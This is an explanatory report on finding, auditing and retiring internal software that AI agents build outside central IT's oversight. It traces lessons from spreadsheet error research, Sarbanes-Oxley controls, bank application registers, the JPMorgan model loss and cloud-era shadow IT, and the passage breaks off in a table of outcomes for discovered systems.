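# Governing internal software built by AI agents outside central IT oversight

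## What agent-built internal software is and how it escapes central IT

Agent-built internal software is software that an AI agent writes or sets up for use inside an organisation. It may be a script, a small application, a scheduled job, a link between two systems, or sometimes another agent. Employees can now get such software by describing what they want, often without the knowledge of central IT, the department formally responsible for an organisation's computer systems and their security. Governing it means finding out that it exists, checking what it does, and removing it once nobody needs it. Organisations have had similar problems with spreadsheets, cloud services that staff signed up for on their own, and earlier tools that let non-programmers automate their work.

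An agent here is software in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses actions and carries them out with tools. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or opening a file. A surrounding program executes the step and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a definition of this kind because it applies however the software is packaged. It covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines that calls a model and runs commands. On a work laptop, either one acts with the rights of the person who started it, so an agent started by someone who can read the customer database can read it too.

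### An analyst's dashboard

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a sales analyst at a wholesaler spends every Monday morning copying regional figures into a slide. She asks an agent on her laptop for a dashboard, a web page of charts that updates itself. The agent writes a script, a text file of instructions that tells the computer to fetch the week's orders from the sales database, add them up by region and draw the charts. The database requires a credential, so the analyst pastes in an access key, which works like a password for programs, and the agent saves it in a file next to the script. The agent then creates a scheduled job, which runs the script at two every morning. Finally, it publishes the charts as a hosted app, a program that runs on a hosting company's servers and that people open in a browser, and leaves the page open to anyone who has the address.

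An analyst can build an internal tool with an AI agent in an afternoon. *The new shadow IT* (Slater-Robins, 2026), a feature in the trade publication ITPro, gives custom dashboards and reporting tools as examples of what staff now build this way. The analyst checks the charts but never looks at the code. This practice is known as vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI system, usually without reading the code it produces.

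Fourteen colleagues in the regional offices start using the page. Eight months later the analyst moves to purchasing, and nobody turns anything off. The job still runs every night, the key still opens the database, and the page still shows numbers, though they may have been wrong since the finance team renamed two product categories in the spring. The dashboard is now an orphan, a system still running after its owner has left or changed jobs. An owner is the named person answerable for a system, including its repair and removal, and the analyst was one only by default. The key is a non-human account, meaning any login, key or access grant that software uses instead of a person.

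Where the nightly job runs determines where someone has to look for it later. In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, a local task runs on the user's own machine, and only while the computer is awake and the app is open. A cloud task runs even when the computer is off. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, scheduled tasks that a user created on a computer move to the cloud automatically if the company's plan has cloud running turned on. A search of the analyst's laptop might then find no job. A job can also be a written instruction instead of a fixed script. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes routines that consist of an instruction and the connections it needs, which the agent carries out afresh every hour, night or week. If the analyst had chosen this method, an agent would work on the sales data every night and choose its own steps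 each time.

An MCP server may also remain from that afternoon, if the analyst added one to let the agent query the sales database directly. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic created so that AI applications can reach outside tools and data and act on a user's behalf. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools such as "look up an order" or "list customers". It can be a small program on a laptop, where, as Canale and Soulis note, it has the permissions of the user's account.

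### Hidden systems, agreed systems and who built them

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 academic works, distinguishes shadow IT from business-managed IT by openness. Shadow IT is software, hardware or services that business units create or use without central IT's agreement or awareness. With business-managed IT, a business unit manages the system openly, by agreement with central IT or with the tasks split between them. The analyst's dashboard is shadow IT. The same code would have been business-managed IT if she had told central IT about it and settled who would look after what.

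Business-managed systems can be large. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT* (Kopper, Fürstenau et al., 2018) describes a German retailer whose e-commerce department built the company's web shop with board funding and without central IT. About 250 people work on the shop, which handles more than 90% of the company's order volume.

Kopper and colleagues also found systems that were only partly hidden. In the marketing group of an electronics company, staff had bought an online tool for organising trade fairs. An IT project manager knew about it but had not begun to monitor it, while marketing's management and the compliance department did not know it existed. Kopper and colleagues therefore treat openness as a matter of degree, and call a system open when the relevant people know of it, monitor it and enforce the existing controls. Klotz and colleagues use a more lenient test, counting a system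 as business-managed once central IT has identified it. The stricter test fits the dashboard better. If a technician notices the page on someone's screen, central IT knows about the dashboard, but the key is still in its file.

Whether an agent built a system is a separate question from whether central IT oversees it. A programmer in central IT may have an agent write most of a payroll interface and then put the code through the usual review, which makes the software agent-built but fully overseen. A spreadsheet macro that an accountant wrote by hand in 2009 and told no one about is outside IT's oversight, even though no agent was involved.

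An approved agent can still create unapproved software. If the wholesaler had bought the analyst's agent with a contract and a security review, that would have settled who may use the product, but not whether a nightly job should read the sales database or whether the results belong on an outside hosting service. Canale and Soulis therefore distinguish the tool an employee adopts from "second-order shadow IT", the scripts, automations and MCP servers that the tool creates.

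A similar gap already exists with simpler AI features. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications networks. One leader described employees using approved technology, on data they were allowed to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved".

Several older terms describe related kinds of software. End-user computing means programs, such as spreadsheets and small databases, made by the people who use them rather than by professional developers. A low-code platform lets people assemble applications from ready-made parts with little programming. A software robot, or RPA bot (for robotic process automation), repeats fixed steps in other systems as a human user would. The dashboard shares something with each of these, since an amateur made it and it runs unattended on somebody's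 credentials.

### What the dashboard goes without

Central IT tends to learn about new software when someone requests money for a licence, permission to install a program, access to a database, or a place in the project queue. The analyst needed none of these. The company already paid for the agent, and she was already allowed to read sales data. Inventory tools list installed products, so they miss a short script that has no installer. On the network, as Canale and Soulis explain, an agent's traffic to its model looks like any other encrypted connection.

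By slipping past those requests the dashboard also missed the services that usually follow from them.

| What central IT normally supplies | What it involves | The analyst's dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Deciding who may open a system, and withdrawing access when people move | Anyone with the address can open the page; the key still works |
| Backup | Keeping copies and checking that they restore | The database has backups; the script exists in one place |
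| Patching | Installing security fixes, including fixes to borrowed components | Nobody updates the components the agent picked |
| Testing | Checking results before people rely on them, and again after changes | The analyst compared one week's totals by eye |
| Records | Documentation and an entry in the list of systems | None |
| Support | Monitoring, repair and response when something breaks | The analyst, until she changed jobs |

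The dashboard has some indirect protection because central IT still runs the database underneath it. Some gaps in the table are more serious than others. If the script were lost, somebody would have to spend another afternoon rebuilding it with an agent. A working key in a forgotten file is worse, because anyone who finds it can read all the data it gives access to, which may be far more than weekly totals by region.

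Nobody at the wholesaler can say how bad the situation is. This uncertainty is the main point of *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which calls such systems "unknown assets". There may be no risk or a critical one, and "the organisation simply doesn't know". The agency warns against assuming that backups, encryption or multi-factor sign-in (a second proof of identity on top of a password) are in place. New Zealand's NCSC adds, in its report for the last quarter of 2025, that a security team cannot monitor or update a system it doesn't know about, or respond quickly when something goes wrong with it.

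A department can keep building its own tools and still get most of these services. At a bank that Kopper and colleagues studied, central IT was setting up a shared development environment with central security and built-in backup. Departments would have to build all their tools there and follow set rules on testing, documentation and access rights.

### Tracking, auditing and retiring

Getting the dashboard under control takes three kinds of work. The first is tracking, which means knowing that the dashboard exists and who answers for it. Organisations usually do this with a register that lists each system's owner, purpose, data used and risk class. Staff can report what they have built, or central IT can find unregistered systems through discovery, which means looking for technical traces such as scheduled jobs and keys in use. The other two kinds of work depend on tracking. The UK agency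 made this point in the sentence *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, which ITPro used as a headline (2026).

Auditing means examining what the system does. For the dashboard, an auditor would check which tables the script reads, whether the key gives access to more than the script needs, who can see the page, and whether the totals are right. The dashboard may well stay after the audit. Klotz and colleagues divide the decision into two steps. The first is whether to keep the system or remove it, and if it stays, the second is whether central IT, the department or both will run it.

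Retiring a system means switching it off, revoking its access, and keeping or deleting its data as required. Completing one of these steps does not complete the others. If someone takes down the wholesaler's web page, the job still reads the database every night, and deleting the job leaves a valid key behind.

### Why people build outside central IT

The analyst had a tedious task and a tool that could eliminate it, and she may never have realised that a rule applied. The NCSC lists equally mundane reasons: approved tools lack a needed function, staff do not realise that their choice introduces a risk, or the process for requesting new tools is slow or ineffective. One manager in the Australian interviews worked in five-year planning cycles and thought them too slow for adopting any new technology.

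The organisation benefits too. At the wholesaler, fifteen people now look at current figures, and the analyst has her Monday mornings free. Of the works that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, a third mention productivity gains, a quarter mention innovation, and another third mention security or privacy risks. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they don't show whether the gains outweigh the risks, but they do suggest that a policy aimed only at stopping people would lose something of value. The NCSC recommends a no-blame approach because staff who see a colleague reprimanded will keep quiet about their own tools, which makes the tools harder to track.

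### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of the academic evidence comes from close study of a few organisations. Of the 107 works reviewed by Klotz and colleagues, 45 were case or interview studies, 11 were survey research, 5 were experiments and 22 contained no empirical data. Case studies can show how a hidden system starts and grows, but they are poor evidence of how common such systems are. Audits, in which inspectors examine real spreadsheets or software robots, come closer to measuring faults, but only in the systems the inspectors know about.

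Interviews and surveys have the same blind spot. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed leaders at the 27 Australian operators between December 2025 and April 2026, and leaders at 26 of them reported unapproved use of AI. None reported hidden agents, and one said "It's just chat". But one participant described staff who had built their own AI systems for searching documents, which leaders learned about only when the builders wanted to share them. Because leaders can learn of such systems this late, their reports are weak evidence that there are no hidden agents.

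Many of the current numbers come from firms that sell a remedy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reported that when the UK agency warned about unapproved AI tools in September 2026, it cited a finding that 71% of UK employees had used them. That finding came from Microsoft, which sells Copilot, the approved substitute that the Australian operators mentioned most often. Canale and Soulis quote a vendor that found at least one MCP server in about half of nearly 10,000 developer environments and estimated that security teams can see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use. They label the second figure as a vendor's study of its own discovery customers. The server count is more trustworthy because the vendor could observe the servers directly, whereas the estimate comes from companies that had already bought a product for finding hidden AI.

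## Spreadsheets from the 1980s to the 2010s: errors, inspections and compulsory registers

Employees were writing their own programs for work before most of them had a computer on their desk. In the 1970s, a manager who wanted a new report from the company mainframe had to ask the data-processing department, the central IT of the day, and could wait a year or more for a programmer. In the middle of that decade, IBM's Canadian subsidiary opened a support desk, called an information centre, whose staff taught employees simple query and reporting tools, helped them when they were stuck, and provided extracts of company data. The employees wrote the programs themselves. Many large companies copied the idea in the early 1980s, as spreadsheet use grew.

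John Rockart and Lauren Flannery, researchers at MIT, interviewed about 200 such users at seven large companies for *The Management of End User Computing* (1983). Some only picked reports from a menu, while others worked in business departments but had in effect become programmers for their colleagues. One central desk could not serve such different people, so Rockart and Flannery recommended support staff inside the departments as well. They proposed few prohibitions and wanted line managers to take much of the responsibility for control.

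Companies differed a good deal on that last point. Maryam Alavi, Ryan Nelson and Ira Weiss sorted their policies into five types in *Strategies for End-User Computing* (1987).

| Strategy | What staff could do | What central IT restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Buy and build what they liked | Nothing, though it offered no help either |
| Monopolist | Little without approval | Most purchases and development, which it kept for itself |
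| Acceleration | Build freely, with training and advice from an information centre | Very little |
| Marketing | Choose their own tools, with good terms on the ones central IT supported | Nothing outright, but other tools got no support |
| Operations-based | Build within company standards | Tools and projects that broke the standards or lacked a business case |

The information centre suited a company that wanted more end-user computing, but it was a weak way to keep track of that computing. Its staff saw only the people who came for help, and a user who had become good at spreadsheets had little reason to come back.

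Strict policies seem to have been rare. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, cites seven studies of corporate controls from 1987 to 1996, which generally found few controls, most of them informal. Yet the spreadsheets were often important. In one organisation, researchers examined all 402 nontrivial spreadsheets and found that 46% rated as important or very important. In a survey of 256 spreadsheet developers, each of whom described one spreadsheet, 42% named the chief executive as the most senior person using its data.

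### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected much of the evidence on errors. His basic measure is the cell error rate, the percentage of cells in which somebody made a mistake, excluding cells that are wrong only because they draw on an earlier mistake. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives an average rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people working alone built spreadsheets for set tasks.

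Professional programmers are not much more accurate than spreadsheet developers when they first write code. Four large collections of industrial data, covering around 10,000 code inspections, show errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. But spreadsheet developers rarely tested their work, while about a third of the effort in software development went into formal testing, according to figures in Panko's earlier review. That testing reduced the error rate to between 0.1% and 0.3% of lines.

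Even a small error rate per cell can make an error likely somewhere in the calculation behind a spreadsheet's final figure. If each cell has the same chance *e* of containing an error, errors occur independently, and the final figure depends on *n* cells, the chance that at least one of those cells is wrong is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 3.9%, that chance is 63% for a chain of 25 cells and 98% for a chain of 100. Even at one error per thousand cells, a 100-cell chain has nearly a one-in-ten chance of containing an error. These figures are rough, because real errors are not independent and two of them sometimes cancel out. But the chains in working spreadsheets can be long. Panko cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the department servers of two organisations, and those spreadsheets averaged more than 4,000 formulas each.

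Critics have good reasons to doubt that the laboratory error rates carry over to offices. Most of the subjects were students, who built sheets of 25 to 50 cells from a word problem. Nobody would use the sheets afterwards, so no colleague would later report odd totals. The wording of a task can itself cause errors. In one experiment, 53% of the errors were omissions, nearly all because people lost track of a few multipliers packed into one passage of the instructions.

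Auditors who measured cell error rates in real spreadsheets mostly found lower rates. The few field figures in Panko's 2000 review range from about 0.4% to 2.5%. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson of Dartmouth College later examined 50 working spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on what counted as an error. They also traced the effects of errors in 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. Many of the errors changed no numbers, others affected parts that hardly mattered, and some substantially affected key results.

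The share of spreadsheets with at least one error depends heavily on the definition of an error. The 2000 review covers audits of 367 spreadsheets and gives an overall figure of 24%. However, 273 of those spreadsheets came from a single 1992 audit that reported only errors large enough to bring in additional tax, and it found such errors in 11%. Among the 54 spreadsheets audited from 1997 onwards, generally with better methods, 91% had errors. Panko later compiled 85 intensive inspections, most of them by commercial auditing firms that spent days on each spreadsheet, and arrived at 94%. Those firms presumably saw the large and valuable models that somebody was willing to pay to have checked, so 94% is not an estimate for spreadsheets in general. It seems safe to say that a large, untested spreadsheet probably contains a mistake, but how often the mistake matters is much less certain.

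### What one reviewer misses

The obvious remedy for spreadsheet errors is to have somebody else check the spreadsheet. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, measured how well that works. He planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 undergraduates studying information systems to look for mistakes, taking steps to stop them from rushing. The students first worked alone, then inspected the same spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three.

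Inspectors working alone caught 63% of the errors, or about five of the eight, while groups caught 83%. In their meetings, group members found no new errors and only pooled what each had already found. One group even left out an error that a member had caught earlier. A company could probably get most of the benefit by having three people inspect separately and then merging their lists.

Extra reviewers also help less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each person had an independent 63% chance of catching every error, three people together would catch 95%. They caught 83%, presumably because some errors are hard for everybody. Another researcher's experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers also suggests this. Three of the 14 planted errors were each noticed by fewer than a tenth of participants, and more than 40% missed even the easiest errors.

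Panko reports that across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, the average detection rate was 60%, so the 1999 result was not a fluke. The problem is not limited to students. In one study, reviewers with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but did not find more errors. A single inspector of ordinary program code catches only 20% to 40% of errors, which is why software companies that take inspection seriously use teams.

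Anyone who signs off a user-built program after one careful reading should therefore expect about a third of its errors to remain, with the more complicated ones most likely to be missed. That figure comes from a test with planted errors, so it won't apply exactly to a payroll sheet or a script. Even so, an organisation that records a program as "reviewed" in its register knows only that some of the errors have probably been removed.

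The builder's confidence is an even poorer guide. In an experiment Panko describes, the median developer put the chance of having made an error at 10%, but 86% of the developers had made one. When they were then asked whether they belonged to the error-free 14%, well over half raised their hands. Panko is equally critical of glancing over the results to see whether they look reasonable, which he calls a "whiskey cure" after the popular remedy that does nothing for a cold. The sales analyst with the dashboard relied on this check when she compared one week's totals by eye.

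A few simple measures help prevent errors. Locking formula cells stops users from typing a number over a formula, a mistake that one survey found in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets. Building in a group may also help. In one experiment, 86% of the spreadsheets that people built alone contained errors, compared with 27% of those built by groups of three, though there were only 15 groups. An earlier experiment found almost no benefit from working in pairs. Panko could find no experimental tests of most published advice on good spreadsheet design.

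### Sarbanes-Oxley and the first compulsory lists

Companies had little external reason to act on any of this until 2002, when the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and elsewhere. Section 404 requires the management of a publicly traded company to assess every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. For larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion. The act does not mention spreadsheets, but the auditing standard that followed extended the controls to all information technology used in financial reporting. Panko and Ordway's *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports one survey in which 87.7% of respondents said that their firms used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting.

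In 2004, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published a method for controlling the spreadsheets that feed a company's accounts. The company first lists these spreadsheets, then ranks each by how likely a misstatement is and how much money it could involve, judging from the spreadsheet's use and complexity. Next it decides how much control the key ones need, compares that with its existing controls, and plans how to close the gaps. The usual controls were passwords and restricted folders, procedures for changing a formula and testing the change, dated versions, backups, and a check of the logic by someone other than the builder.

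When an auditor finds that poor spreadsheet controls amount to a "material weakness", a defect serious enough that a significant misstatement could go undetected, the company has to disclose it in its annual report. Coster, Leon and colleagues (2011), in *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice*, cite a count of 113 annual reports, from 77 companies, that disclosed such weaknesses between 2004 and the first half of 2008. One was from the furniture retailer Design Within Reach, which admitted in 2006 that it had no controls throughout the year to keep unauthorised people from changing data or formulas.

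Coster and colleagues also surveyed 38 publicly traded American companies to see what the law had changed. They asked only about the spreadsheets that mattered most to the accounts, so the answers should describe the companies' strongest controls. Not every company answered every question.

| Control over critical accounting spreadsheets | Companies that had it |
|---|---|
| Regular backups | 27 of 31 |
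| Limited access to archived files | 23 of 30 |
| Documented checks that data going in and out are complete and accurate | 19 of 31 |
| A checklist or protocol for reviewers | 18 of 31 |
| Documented procedure for testing changes | 39% |
| Documented procedure for tracking changes | 26% |
| Formal procedure for developing new spreadsheets | 4 of 31 |
| A computing policy specific to spreadsheets | 3 of 24 |
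| Standards for style, design and documentation | 2 of 31 |

Somebody can apply most of the controls near the top of the table to a whole file server at once, and most respondents said the IT department ran the backups. The controls near the bottom depend on many builders changing how they work. Eight years after the act, few companies had achieved that, and nearly four in five respondents said they used at least as many spreadsheets in financial reporting as before.

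At 11 of 24 companies, internal reviewers had found lapses in following the spreadsheet controls, and at 5 of 24 they had documented errors in financial statements that came from spreadsheets. The sample is small, and Coster and colleagues recruited it partly through professional networks of auditors, so the companies may well have been more attentive than average. Even so, seven of 23 respondents said their reviewers had little or no experience of the subject a spreadsheet dealt with, so those reviewers could spot a broken formula but would probably miss a wrong accounting rule.

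Section 404 covers only some of the software that staff build. It would cover the analyst's dashboard at the wholesaler if the company's shares traded in the United States and the regional totals fed into the published accounts. If she used the totals only for a Monday slide, then even if the next file held a live database key, no one would have to list the dashboard.

### How one bank built its register

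Some banks looked beyond accounting applications. AIB Capital Markets, a division of the Irish bank AIB, set out to register every critical application that its business units had built. McGeady and McGouran (2009), who both worked there, describe the project in *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets*. A 2004 policy already made business managers responsible for meeting basic development standards, but it had not worked well because the required controls and how people applied them varied from place to place.

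The project team began in 2006 by visiting every business unit, from the management board down, to brief it and ask it to name a contact. The contacts received the policy, a questionnaire for judging how critical an application was, and a form with 18 items of information to complete for each application. The contact, a project member and an outside consultant then went through the list in a workshop. Contacts often discovered at this point that a spreadsheet they used every day was not critical to the bank. The consultant wrote up each application with an initial plan for it, the contact checked the write-up for mistakes, and the team entered it in the register.

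The plans varied by application: some applications needed only documentation, a test, or minor repairs such as locked cells and input checks, while others had to be moved to a sturdier platform or be replaced by a new system. For every application on the critical list, analysts took a copy, studied it with its owner, tested it, and wrote a specification and a user guide. The bank also set up a controlled storage environment with automated auditing of spreadsheets. Each business area paid for the work on its own applications.

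This work took one full-time and two part-time employees, plus an outside project manager and six analysts, who left at the end of 2007. One coordinator stayed on to maintain the register. The bank identified about five times as many critical user-built applications as it had in the top tier of its Sarbanes-Oxley list. If that ratio is at all typical, a company that lists only its accounting spreadsheets misses most of the programs it depends on. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (2008), an account of a similar project at another bank, also describes the Sarbanes-Oxley criteria as useful but too narrow. That bank wrote its own criteria, which covered any application it needed to operate a core business function.

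McGeady and McGouran report that business units did not want to give up their applications, and that central IT did not want to take over programs it had not helped build. The new policy left business owners responsible for the integrity of their applications and made central IT responsible only for the controlled environment around them. A third group, operational risk, decided whether a department could build critical applications at all, based on the department's technical skill and whether the application suited development outside central IT. McGeady and McGouran also advise against presenting such a project as an extension of Sarbanes-Oxley, a name that many colleagues had come to dread.

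The account is weak evidence that registers prevent harm, because McGeady and McGouran give no number of errors found or losses avoided, and they were describing their own employer's project. The register also depended on what the contacts chose to report. The bank's patient conversations with them probably produced better answers than an emailed form would have, but the register could still have missed an application whose builder had left and which no one remembered.

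### Model rules and the JPMorgan loss

In the United States, bank supervisors covered spreadsheets in their guidance on "models". The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance in April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. Many spreadsheets fit that definition, and OCC (2011) singled out user-built spreadsheets and databases as "particularly prone to model risk".

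Supervisors expected banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development "or recently retired", as quoted in *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?*, a page by CIMCON, which sells spreadsheet-control software. People with no stake in the outcome were to validate each model and review it at least once a year. The supervisors wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill to find faults and enough standing to get them fixed. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed the problems.

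JPMorgan Chase put a spreadsheet-based model into use nine months later. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank measured the danger with value at risk, an estimate of the most that a portfolio should lose on all but the worst few days. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit. The bank was already preparing a replacement model and approved it at the end of the month. The reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put the office back within its limit while the traders kept adding to the position.

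The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that somebody had to copy and paste data by hand from one to the next. The bank's model reviewers considered this process prone to error but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it. The office never finished the automation, and the reviewers did not follow up. The model's developer had not built one of this kind before and had asked for more help than he got.

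One formula was meant to measure how far a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum instead. For a rise from 100 to 110, the correct answer is about 9.5% (10 divided by 105), but the spreadsheet's formula gives 4.8% (10 divided by 210). Because the sum is twice the average, every movement looked half as large as it was, and the position looked less volatile. The task force concluded that the mistake had probably lowered the value at risk. It could not say by how much, because it did not know whether the error affected every instrument, and because other parts of the calculation would have offset some of the effect.

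The bank went back to the old model in May 2012, when it disclosed the losses. A Senate subcommittee that investigated put them at no less than $6.2 billion, and in 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. The traders' bets, rather than the formula, lost the money. The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, so managers had many other warnings. But the spreadsheet removed one of the most prominent warnings when it might have forced a discussion.

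A register would not have helped here, because the bank already knew about the model and its hand-copied spreadsheets, and had specialists review it. The reviewers missed a mistake in a single formula, which is unsurprising given the inspection experiments. Their failure to enforce the condition they had set is harder to excuse, since enforcing it only required someone to check on a set date whether the office had finished the work.

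### Where the banking rules stand in late 2026

American supervisors loosened their position on 17 April 2026, when the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, drops mathematical theories from it, and expressly excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The agencies describe a model inventory as common industry practice. They do not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

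JPMorgan's spreadsheets would still count as a model under this definition because they applied financial theory to estimate a risk, but a script that adds up orders by region would not. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance as too new and fast-changing, and left banks to work out suitable controls themselves. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the agency's 2011 document, announced that the three supervisors planned a request for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

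Germany had the most detailed requirements for a register. BaFin (2021), the country's financial supervisor, required banks to have rules for identifying, documenting and testing every application that a business unit's staff had developed or ran themselves. Banks also had to classify each application by how much protection it needed. A central register was to record at least the application's name and purpose, its version history, whether the bank had built it in-house, the technology, the risk classification, and the people responsible for its content and for its technical side. Naming two people instead of one makes it less likely that an application will be left with nobody responsible for it. But the minimum list doesn't include the data or login that an application uses, so a bank could comply and still not know which keys to revoke when it switched an application off.

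According to the Bundesbank's *BAIT / DORA Supervisory requirements for IT and digital operational resilience*, these requirements, known by the German abbreviation BAIT, no longer cover institutions that must manage their technology risks under DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025. For the remaining institutions, they lapse at the end of 31 December 2026. The new version of BaFin's broader risk-management circular, *MaRisk* (2026), does not carry over their detail. It covers technical resources in two general paragraphs, neither of which mentions user-built applications. According to Bundesbank and BaFin's *Die 10. MaRisk* (2026), the new version took effect on publication at the end of June, with a transition period until 1 January 2027 for any additional requirements.

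EU law still imposes the duty, in more general terms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which fills in the details of DORA and remains in force, sets rules for acquiring, developing and maintaining systems. Article 16(9), as reproduced by Springlex (2024), extends them to systems "developed or managed by users outside the ICT function", in proportion to the risk (ICT means information and communication technology).

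*EUC, EULA and Shadow IT* (2024), an answer to a question put to ESMA, the EU's securities markets supervisor, classifies end-user computing tools and shadow IT as "ICT assets" under DORA. Financial firms must therefore identify, document and manage them like any other ICT assets, and must also take steps to ensure that only authorised software is installed. On that reading, a bank must identify a script that an agent writes on an employee's laptop in Frankfurt, while the same script in New York falls outside the American model guidance.

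## Shadow IT in the cloud years: why it arose and what happened once it was found

Spreadsheets let employees write their own programs, but those programs ran on computers and software that central IT had supplied. Around 2010, departments also began to get entire systems from outside. Many were software as a service, which runs on the vendor's computers and which customers rent and open in a browser. A sales team that wanted its own customer database had once needed a server, someone to install the software and a budget for both, so central IT usually heard about the plan. Now the team needed only a browser and a monthly fee that a manager could approve as an expense.

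Employees also brought shadow IT to work on their own phones and tablets. *Exploring the Shadows* (Györy, Cleven and colleagues, 2012) describes Napa County, California, where government employees insisted on using their own mobile devices for work. The county's security chief could ban the devices or make them comply with the regulations. He chose to add software through which any device could reach the county's systems securely. The county reportedly became more productive and saved money, though that account comes from Good Technology, which sold such software.

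### Why departments went around central IT

Of the academic works that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 41% cite poor understanding between central IT and business departments as a cause of shadow IT, and the same share cite shortcomings in the official systems. Thirty per cent cite employees' own ambitions or the example of their colleagues. Central IT's slowness and the growing ease of getting software each appear in 21%, and the hope of lower costs in 19%. Only 12% mention missing or weak rules.

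Only 5% of the works discuss removing these causes by closing the gaps in official systems, while 27% discuss setting policies and 22% discuss monitoring. Better systems might not be enough, though. Klotz and colleagues cite a study by Steffi Haag and others in which users and non-users of shadow systems found the official system equally useful.

Györy and colleagues interviewed one senior manager, usually the head of IT, at each of ten Swiss and German organisations. The weaknesses that most often led to shadow IT were official systems that did not adapt to a department's work, slow delivery, high initial cost, and no way to try a system before committing. A cloud service largely avoids the last three, since a team can open a trial account the same day and test it on real work. That testing may put company data, such as the customer list, on the vendor's servers before the trial ends.

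### Uncontrolled risk or useful innovation

Some researchers treated shadow IT mainly as a security problem. *Shadow IT - A view from behind the curtain* (Silic and Back, 2014) analysed a database of unapproved software used at work. The software included utility tools and "greynet" programs, which staff install themselves, such as messaging or file-sharing tools. Four of the nine organisations Silic and Back studied had no policy that covered shadow IT. Hidden systems also often depend on one or two people. Business managers tend to worry less than IT managers. In another study that Klotz and colleagues cite, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of ten business managers did.

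Sandy Behrens, who wrote some of the first academic papers on shadow systems, argued in 2009 that they fill a gap between what users need and what central IT provides, and can be a source of innovation. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a web platform that employees built to handle construction drawings, order schedules and calculations for sales representatives and engineers.

Györy and colleagues found organisations acting on both views. Those that favoured control tried to approve every system centrally, and one government body had dismissed two people in a year for installing their own software. This works only if central IT notices new needs early, which is hard when, as at one car company, each IT employee serves 80 users. At the other extreme, a university department with 150 users let staff choose their own tools but made them responsible for the tools' security. Other organisations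 allowed freedom within limits. A financial firm, for example, let its designers use Macs if they handled security, operation and support themselves.

The organisations gave employees the most freedom with scripts, including spreadsheet macros. Nine of the ten kept other software under central control, but only one did the same with scripts. A large bank had a budget for integrating employees' scripts once the business depended on them. This tolerance dates from a time when few employees could write a script.

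Györy and colleagues did not measure whether any of the approaches led to fewer breaches or better tools, so we cannot tell from the interviews which works best. They also did part of the research in the interest of Salesforce, which sells cloud software and benefits when departments can buy it freely.

### What became of 27 discovered systems

Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, asked what organisations do with a shadow system after they find it. They conducted 35 interviews with builders, users, IT managers and consultants, and profiled 27 systems at organisations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. Organisations discover many such systems through some other event, such as a reorganisation, a large IT project or a breakdown. One company found an administrators' tool when it moved to Windows 7. During an IT assessment, a large hospital found a pilot in which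 doctors consulted one another over Google Hangouts, a chat and video service.

The researchers coded each system for technical and social defects. Technical defects included an outdated platform and poor connections to other systems. Social defects involved the people and tasks around the system, and included dependence on one employee, an unreliable vendor and a faulty business rule. The researchers also recorded how widely people used the system, whether its task mattered to the organisation, how strict the IT policies were, and whether the department and central IT trusted each other.

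| Outcome | Systems | Defects | Other conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased out without a replacement | 4 | Technical and social in all 4 | Narrow use; unimportant task | GPS computers in waste trucks |
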